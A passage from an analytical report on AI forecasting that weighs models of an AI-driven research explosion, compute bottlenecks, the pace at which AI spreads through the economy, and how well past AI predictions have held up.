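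Estimates of r are probably also too high because computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they cover, and some algorithms are much more useful at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which brings large gains over older designs when trained with a lot of computing power, but relatively small gains when trained with little. Automated researchers working on fixed hardware might find fewer improvements like that.

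Chan and colleagues calculate from Ho and Whitfill's figures that full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if r stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared. Their calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubled the pace, the same r would give a tenfold speedup in about 23 months.

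Tadepalli thinks these calculations also leave out a condition, because they treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to both become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and take over the remaining tasks fast enough. If it takes them over too slowly, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If it takes them over without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour across more and more tasks.

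He measures the second kind using METR's time horizons. By his estimate, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the research work that people still had to do. This gives a return of 3.45 on the same scale as r, well above the threshold, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. A constant gap between test horizons and horizons on real work would not change this result, which depends only on how fast the horizon grows. If Naam is right that the gap is widening, AI is taking over research tasks more slowly than Tadepalli assumes.

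Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49 percent produced an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are too uncertain and describe past AI development. The simulations are more useful for identifying which input matters most. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Better data on how quickly AI companies are reducing the computing power needed for a given task would therefore improve the forecast more than better data on any other input. His model covers only the chips that run automated researchers, not the chips they need for experiments.

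Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI progress can keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From how much engineers said AI helped them, they roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, AI's contribution to its own research was too weak to sustain the acceleration, although they thought it was getting stronger. The paper was published in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

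### Whether computing power would hold automated researchers back

The formula for doubling times assumes that twice as many automated researchers do twice as much research. But the researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and if the hardware is fixed, the compute available for experiments does not grow. More researchers might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully, or they might just wait for the same chips.

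Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is above 1, the two are good substitutes, and additional researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, they are poor substitutes, and however many researchers a company adds, progress can speed up only so much. When labour and compute start out equally important, the limit is

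greatest possible speedup = 2^(σ / (1 − σ))

Research can become at most twice as fast if σ is 0.5, and at most 32 times as fast if σ is 0.83. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a limit of about 30 times for a σ of 0.83, assuming an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. A shortage of compute could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow decades of progress in a year or two. Davidson quotes Epoch AI's objection that any acceleration would end once compute became the bottleneck, but Epoch AI also said that nobody had a good estimate of how soon that would happen.

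Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During those years compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so they examined how much more of it the companies used per employee. They got a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

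They then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that testing an idea for a leading model requires an experiment nearly as large as the model. Because leading models keep growing, they counted the number of such experiments a company could run, instead of its total research compute, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

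This evidence is too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, one of the two quantities in the second estimate. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

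How high r must be for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, only part of r counts, because doubling the labour no longer doubles the research. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input, so they divide r by three, which lowers their figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, r would have to exceed about 1.8. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires discoveries to get easier as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

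The underlying question is how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already make some predictions from very small training runs, and automated researchers might learn to make better ones. They also argue that AI progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, which suggests that labour matters a lot today. But having ten times as many researchers might not help equally, since companies may already have about as many as their chips can support.

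Adding chips would ease the shortage. Davidson has also worked with Basil Halperin and other economists on a model in which AI automates both hardware and software research. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, automating both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. But that path is slower, because companies must manufacture and install better chips before researchers can use them.

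### How long the acceleration could last

With an r of 2 and a first doubling of six months, the tenth doubling takes about eight days and the twentieth about six hours. Large training runs can currently take three months or more, so the formula must stop holding well before the point where its output becomes infinite.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines this failure. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, each of which has to finish before the next system can benefit. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Infinite growth by a fixed date would require infinitely many rounds before that date, so generation times would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to be finite. The total would be finite if each round took half as long as the last, but not if the second round took half as long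 as the first, the third took a third as long as the first, and so on.

As long as a round has some minimum length, the curve never becomes vertical. It may still be very steep, for example if every round doubles efficiency and the rounds get shorter as they do with an r of 2, until they reach the minimum.

| Shortest possible round | Increase in efficiency after 24 months |
|---|---|
| 6 months (no acceleration) | 16-fold |
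| 3 months | 64-fold |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold |

Companies may be able to shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, though nobody knows by how much. Ord would like companies to report their generation times.

He considers it plausible that progress would first accelerate as AI replaced human researchers, then continue at a faster but steady exponential pace once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off because of limits on chips, training data, or neural networks themselves. The leveling off could happen before AI had far surpassed people at everything.

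Ord also warns that nobody can tell from a short period of rising growth whether an explosion will continue. Growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent in successive months would mean faster-than-exponential progress, but that pattern would never produce infinite growth, even if it continued. The process could still be dangerous, because even a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into each year.

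Most models of the loop measure efficiency, so they describe a rapid increase in the amount of AI labour. Ord calls this a labour explosion and points out that it may not be an intelligence explosion. Even with unlimited computing power, current training methods might not produce a system that excels at tasks whose results nobody can score reliably.

### From AI research to every other field

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving scores on AI research benchmarks, from the broad capabilities that make AI useful across the economy. A feedback loop could greatly improve narrow capabilities while improving broad ones much less. In that case, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) might arrive long before Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

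The main reason to expect a delay is that data can be harder to get in fields other than AI research. An automated AI researcher can change a training method, run it and measure the result without leaving the data centre. A system learning to negotiate contracts or run a hospital ward needs to learn the effects of its actions, and much of that information exists only in those workplaces. If it practises only on tests that its developers can score, it may become very good at them without getting better at the job.

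Tadepalli finds this argument plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position. He is more confident that METR's findings about Anthropic aren't evidence either way, because they concern only AI research. Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is also compatible with a long delay.

People who expect a quick transition reply that a SAR could work on this problem directly. Human experts become skilled with far less data than today's models use, so learning from little data must be possible. Automated researchers could look for ways to do it. AI systems can also pool what they learn. Ten thousand copies of an AI system working for four hours could together accumulate 40,000 hours of experience, as much as a lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year gains in 20 years.

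Running many copies of an AI could make up for a shortage of experience, but it would help less when feedback arrives slowly. If ten thousand copies each recommended a cancer treatment today, they would still have to wait five years to learn how many patients survived that long. In the meantime, they could study existing records, as human doctors do. That might be enough to match the best doctors, but new treatments would still need new results. The argument for delay is therefore stronger for medical discoveries than for expertise in a field with good records.

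Mathematics shows how far AI can go when feedback is fast. A mathematical AI can attempt as many problems as its computing power allows, without waiting for anything to happen in the world. The progress from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to the Navier–Stokes solution in 2026 is strong evidence that AI can surpass the best human experts within a few years in fields where feedback is this fast.

But models that excelled at mathematics still lacked expert ability in some other fields, as Patel's complaint about video editing and Epoch AI's trial on its own work showed. If skill spread automatically from checkable fields to the rest, these models should have done better. However, no SAR had been assigned to correct their weaknesses, so their results don't show how quickly a SAR could correct them.

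AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how easily its results can be checked. A researcher can measure whether a new method makes training cheaper, but may need a large experiment to find out whether it works at full scale. A SAR would need good judgement about which experiments to run, so it would be stronger evidence than a mathematical AI that AI can do well in other fields. It still might lack the judgement of an experienced surgeon or diplomat.

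AI can propose a drug quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to rely more on slow, costly or unreliable feedback from the real world than progress in mathematics or coding does. After designing a vaccine, for example, people still have to manufacture it, distribute it and give it to each patient.

Slow trials are stronger evidence against a rapid transformation of medicine than against an early TED-AI. TED-AI only has to do better than top experts at cognitive tasks, and human experts also have to wait for trials. If an AI chose better drug candidates and designed better trials than any scientist, it could meet the definition years before its first drug reached patients. Evidence that AI makes worse medical judgements than experts given the same records would count more directly against an early TED-AI.

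Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, which leaves little time for a delay between SAR and TED-AI. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50 percent chance. Since TED-AI would also be superhuman at AI research, that forecaster must think TED-AI has about a 71 percent chance of arriving by then if SAR does. Someone who gave SAR the same 70 percent chance, but gave TED-AI only a 20 percent chance of following by then, would put TED-AI before 2028 at 14 percent.

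## How fast AI capabilities turn into economic change

The main evidence for the gradual view is the history of earlier technologies, especially electricity. Data on the spread of AI itself have also been available since 2023.

### Forty years from power station to productivity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920. Manufacturing productivity growth accelerated only then, to about 5 percent a year during the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

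In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts, which saved little.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. An owner could then use a cheaper single-storey building, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. But this layout usually required a new factory, and few owners would demolish an old one that still made money. Engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, and electricity had to get cheaper. David attributed about half of the acceleration in the 1920s to the spread of motors.

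Firms that adopt AI don't have to wait for their buildings to wear out, so part of this delay does not apply to them. But they still have to find a better way to organise the work.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. For two years, ten of them redesign how the firm works while the other 90 keep producing. Measured output per worker falls from 1 to 0.9, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. Then the ten return to production, and the 100 workers together make 120 units a day. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2, although the real improvement on the old method is 20 percent.

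The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and rise in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Because of this pattern, weak productivity figures in the early years of a technology are compatible with large gains later, but they are equally compatible with a technology that never produces them. Signs that firms are reorganising would be better evidence of which is happening.

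Most firms seem to have barely started changing how they work to make use of AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 65 percent of American employees in organisations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. By August, only 26 percent of all employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using AI. If the J-curve applies to AI, many firms have yet to go through the initial dip in productivity.

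### A quarter of American firms

The best measure of AI adoption by American firms is a Census Bureau survey sent to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the series. The share of firms that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25 percent by 1 November 2026. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 28.2 percent expected to be using it within six months.

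The series has two breaks, both from changes to the question's wording. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and that the share had risen from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent. Broadening the question to cover any business function raised the share to about 18 percent. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). This change made little visible difference to the share.

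If adoption follows an S-curve, its growth rate depends on the odds, meaning the number of firms that use AI divided by the number that don't. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, before the second break, the odds rose from 0.209 to 0.326:

growth rate = ln(0.326 / 0.209) / 0.88 years ≈ 0.5 a year

At that rate, adoption takes about 4.4 years to climb from 25 to 75 percent of firms, compared with 7.3 years at a rate of 0.3, and would reach 75 percent in early 2031. The answers to the older question also give a rate of about 0.5, so AI has spread at a fairly steady pace for three years while its abilities improved enormously. That supports the gradual view, although the calculation relies on a few points from a noisy survey.

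AI adoption may be speeding up, judging by firms' own forecasts. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. By November 2026, adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

### Use, payment and profit

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) covers organisations worldwide. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares such surveys with records from Ramp, a business payments company.

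| What counts | Among whom | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regular use in at least one business function | Organisations in 97 countries (McKinsey) | Nearly 90 percent |
| Active use | Firms in four rich countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | 69 percent |
| A payment for AI during the month | American firms in Ramp's records (Benaich) | 55.9 percent |
| Any effect on operating profit | Organisations worldwide (McKinsey) | 37 percent |
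| Any use in the last two weeks | American firms (Census Bureau) | 25 percent |
| Daily use at work | American employees (Gallup) | 16 percent |

Much of the spread between surveys comes from who answers them. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, while the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Even firms that use AI may use it only a little. The executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

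Gallup also found that AI use varied widely by industry. In technology, 44 percent of employees used AI daily in August 2026, compared with 29 percent in finance and between 8 and 17 percent in seven other industries. People who work in technology may therefore overestimate how far AI has spread.

Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said that AI had made them more productive, but the share of organisations reporting any profit effect did not change in a year. Employees may be saving time on tasks that weren't holding the organisation back. Competition may also pass the gains to customers. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time, clients will eventually demand lower fees. Flat profits are therefore weaker evidence against an economic effect than flat productivity would be. But productivity looks flat as well, since nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no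 effect on it over three years.

They reported just as little effect on employment. In 95.7 percent of answers to the Census Bureau's survey last winter, businesses said AI had not changed their number of employees, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs says companies have historically delayed layoffs from automation until downturns. If they do so again, AI could have little visible effect on jobs for years and then a large one within months.

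### Fast growth from a small base

The figures from AI companies look very different. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to its securities filing. Part of that growth came from taking customers from OpenAI. Revenue is stronger evidence than user counts, which include people who use AI only once a week. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. By early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate.

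Both sets of figures can be true because AI revenue started from almost nothing. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic earns $68 billion a year. That is about 0.2 percent of American GDP, and some of the money comes from other countries. Revenue can easily grow twelvefold to that level while productivity statistics hardly move.

Anthropic's growth had slowed to 47 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. At that pace, its annual revenue would reach about $320 billion in late 2027 and $1.5 trillion, about 4.5 percent of today's American GDP, in late 2028. Either the company's growth will slow much more, or the effect on the wider economy will become hard to miss within about two years.

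So far, the clearest effect in the national statistics comes from building data centres. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centres have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022, and it counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The job gains and layoffs aren't directly comparable, because the layoff count leaves out firms that simply stopped hiring.

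For the short-window view, revenue matters more than the number of firms using AI, because revenue pays for chips and researchers. AI companies can automate their own research before most other firms adopt AI, so a Census figure showing that 25 percent of firms use AI is no evidence against a SAR in 2027. For the multi-year view, the useful data measure how deeply customers rely on AI, such as how much work they let it finish without checking. Revenue is an indirect measure of this, since customers may pay as much for a supervised assistant as for an unsupervised one.

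The gradual view depends on the adoption and productivity figures. The strongest evidence against it would be a clear rise in the adoption rate after better models came out, along with signs that firms were reorganising quickly. Fast-growing revenue alone doesn't contradict the gradual view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect capable products and rapid early uptake in fields such as software.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

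Science is a good place to look for faster change because scientists use AI more than most other workers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combines 15 million conversations with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of those surveyed used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

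Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later work, such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 percent of them and shrunk for about 25 percent. Among scientists who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time verifying the AI's output.

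If a laboratory's scientists think of ten hypotheses a month and can test ten, using AI to think of 15 leaves five more untested each month. They make more discoveries only if AI also helps them choose better hypotheses or test them faster. James Zou, who builds automated virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that robots can so far carry out a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

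The survey relied on scientists' own estimates, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI. OpenAI's data suggest a similar pattern. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Yet 98 percent of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Both studies come from companies that sell AI to scientists, so the finding about bottlenecks is more credible than those about time saved.

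### How GATE produces rapid growth

Some economic models allow growth far faster than anything in the historical record. The most detailed is GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025 as an interactive simulation. It joins a model of AI development to a model of economic growth:

1. Each year the economy divides its output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, AI chips, and research into better hardware and software.
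2. More chips and better software raise effective compute.
3. As effective compute rises, AI becomes able to do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Running it on those tasks takes computing power too.
4. The automated tasks raise output, which pays for more investment the next year.

Growth speeds up because AI turns labour into something that an economy can build. Normally a country can double its machines but not its workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears, and

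growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

An economy that invests 30 percent of its output, gets half a unit of output a year from each unit of capital, and loses 5 percent of its capital a year would grow by 10 percent a year (0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05) without any new inventions. Better technology would add to that rate. With GATE's default settings, the simulated economy grows several times as fast as today's even before AI can do every task. The optimal investment in AI in the model is also much higher than what companies are investing, even though they will invest more than $1 trillion worldwide in 2026.

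These results depend on assumptions that people who hold the gradual view reject. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do is a function of effective compute, so enough computing power eventually automates everything. Investors in the model foresee the payoff. Very rapid investment is more expensive, but there is no separate delay while firms reorganise or legislators change the law. GATE is therefore most useful for showing what would follow if capability were the only obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are already safer than human drivers.

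### The slowest essential tasks

The main economic objection to such forecasts is that the tasks AI can't do will cap growth. A hospital with instant diagnosis still needs nurses to turn patients over in bed. As automated tasks become cheap, most spending goes to the tasks AI can't do, and further improvement in the automated ones adds little to growth.

How tight the cap is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which also determines how far automated researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose that all tasks start out equally important, AI does a share a of them in unlimited quantity, and the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks. Then

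greatest possible output = (1 / (1 − a))^(1 / (1 − σ)) times the original

| Tasks automated | Output if tasks combine in fixed proportions (σ = 0) | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The objection is strong when AI automates half of the tasks, because doubling output over 20 years adds only about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. It is much weaker at 90 percent, where even with fixed proportions output could rise tenfold, or 12 percent a year for 20 years. Tasks that AI cannot do therefore rule out explosive growth only if they make up a large part of the economy and stay out of reach for a long time.

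The table's figures are optimistic because they assume displaced workers can change jobs at once, whereas a laid-off accountant would need time to retrain as a nurse. If no displaced worker changed jobs and tasks had to be combined in fixed proportions, output wouldn't rise at all, however much work AI did. Slow retraining could therefore limit growth as much as the technology does.

GATE already accounts for this problem by treating tasks as imperfect substitutes. The cap doesn't hold in GATE because AI eventually learns the remaining tasks. The dispute is mainly about how long AI will take to learn the last ones, many of which involve physical work, where AI has made much less progress than in mathematics or code.

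### What economists, executives and AI researchers expect

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary far more than the adoption figures do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He got this roughly by multiplying the share of tasks that AI would profitably take over (about 5 percent) by the average cost saving (about 14 percent). The method is sound for small changes, but the inputs predate agents that can do days of programming work. If AI took over half of all tasks and saved 50 percent of their cost, the same multiplication would give 25 percent.

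The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues early in 2026 expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over three years and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. A productivity gain of nearly half a percentage point a year would be noticeable in national statistics, but it is far below the growth that GATE produces. Most of the executives had seen no effect yet, so they were already predicting an acceleration.

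AI researchers expect much larger changes, but they are very uncertain about the dates. In the most recent large survey, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the median for full automation was 2164. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap between the two recent forecasts by saying that full automation also requires deployment. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. The questions differed mainly in that one was about tasks and the other about occupations, so the gap may reflect the wording more than how slowly researchers expect AI to spread. The researchers also answered in 2023, before most of the progress that has since changed other forecasts.

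## How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI, because it hasn't arrived and most of the predicted dates are still ahead. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But forecasters have also predicted many nearer-term outcomes, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, and enough of those predictions have reached their target dates to allow some comparison.

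### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what several groups had expected. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
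|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
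| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most on the two benchmarks, so the typical forecaster was further off than the table shows. The largest error was in mathematics, where the median date from more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was 28 years too late. Todd later put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

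Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread low benchmark scores. Because scores follow an S-curve, the improvement that takes a model from 2 to 4 percent would take a better model from 10 to about 20 percent, rather than to 12.

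By his account, company leaders did fairly well. Someone who read a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have been about right. Tripling a six-month prediction adds only a year, but the same proportional error adds much more to a longer prediction. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, about two years ahead. If that took three times as long, powerful AI would arrive in early 2031. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

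*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, gives a harsher assessment. It lists five settled predictions, of which one came true. The misses include a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one by Amodei that AI would write 90 percent of code by the end of that year. Five predictions is a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent ones. It also gives a near miss the same grade as a complete failure. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's own code by May 2026, so for his own company Amodei was too early by months.

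Todd is scoring a debate he took part in, and his scoring now favours his side. Critics had accused him of buying into company hype in his March 2025 argument. He reports his own mistakes, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 that may prove too high. But he chose which questions to discuss, and many of them concern benchmarks. An earlier analysis on Open Philanthropy's site found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

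Other evidence partly supports him. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines 38 questions from a 2022 tournament that have since resolved. Participants there also underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, and superforecasters underestimated them most.

But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose respondents mostly predicted the year accurately. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent. They underestimated scores on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, by 13 points and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20. These respondents expected more from AI by the end of 2025 than Todd, one of the optimists on his panel, expected by the end of 2026. The choice of forecasters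 can therefore matter as much as the difficulty of the question.

### How the three views have done

The short-window view has done best on benchmarks and revenue. Its record on real work is worse if Naam is right. He calculates that the tasks *AI 2027* predicted AI could complete 80 percent of the time were more than 110 times as long as the tasks it completed at that rate in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. Like his other ratios, this one could be far too high if some of the companies' tasks were impossible.

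The multi-year view has fared worst in mathematics. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress there in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Forecasts about learning on the job have done better so far, though 2028 and 2032, the years for which Patel gave even odds, haven't arrived.

The gradual view correctly predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but Todd and most other forecasters expected the same, so this doesn't favour one view over another. Narayanan and Kapoor made a more distinctive prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The prediction therefore looks much less likely to hold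 than it did in 2025, although matching the best people isn't the same as clearly outperforming them.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project's past forecasts show how its members changed their minds. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, which they define as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Most of the dates come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026.

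| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project's most likely year was 2027. That December, its new model moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. Several newspapers reported this as Kokotajlo postponing his forecast from 2027 to the 2030s, but they had compared the old most likely year with dates the new model produced using Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years since April.

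In spring 2026 the dates moved earlier again, after new models continued the fast growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the dates hardly changed. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at only 50%.

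### Good updating or oversensitivity

Forecasters can reasonably revise often, but if they use all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Lifland's early record fails this test, probably because he was reacting too slowly to new evidence. His median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031, so by 2024 an observer could have guessed which way he would move next.

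Repeated reversals can be a sign of reacting too strongly. There is a simple limit on how much a good forecaster's probability should move. For an event that must happen or not by a fixed date, and a starting probability p,

expected sum of squared changes until the answer is known = p × (1 − p)

If a good forecaster starts at 50 percent, the squares of their revisions should add up to 0.25 on average, including the final move to certainty. Six revisions of 20 percentage points each, in any direction, already add up to 0.24 (6 × 0.2²). Twenty would add up to 0.8, and a good forecaster should rarely exceed 0.25 by that much. The AI Futures Project has made only a handful of large revisions since April 2025, too few to show by this measure alone that it overreacts to new evidence.

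The group's main input, its estimate of how much AI helps with research, is a better reason for concern. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because METR's trial had found that AI slowed programmers down. Lower estimates of AI's help also pushed the December model's dates later. Early in 2026, the group estimated that this help had reached only 17 percent of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that point. By November, it thought AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have become that much more useful in under a year, but if the measurements are mostly noise, the group has been revising its dates in response to noise.

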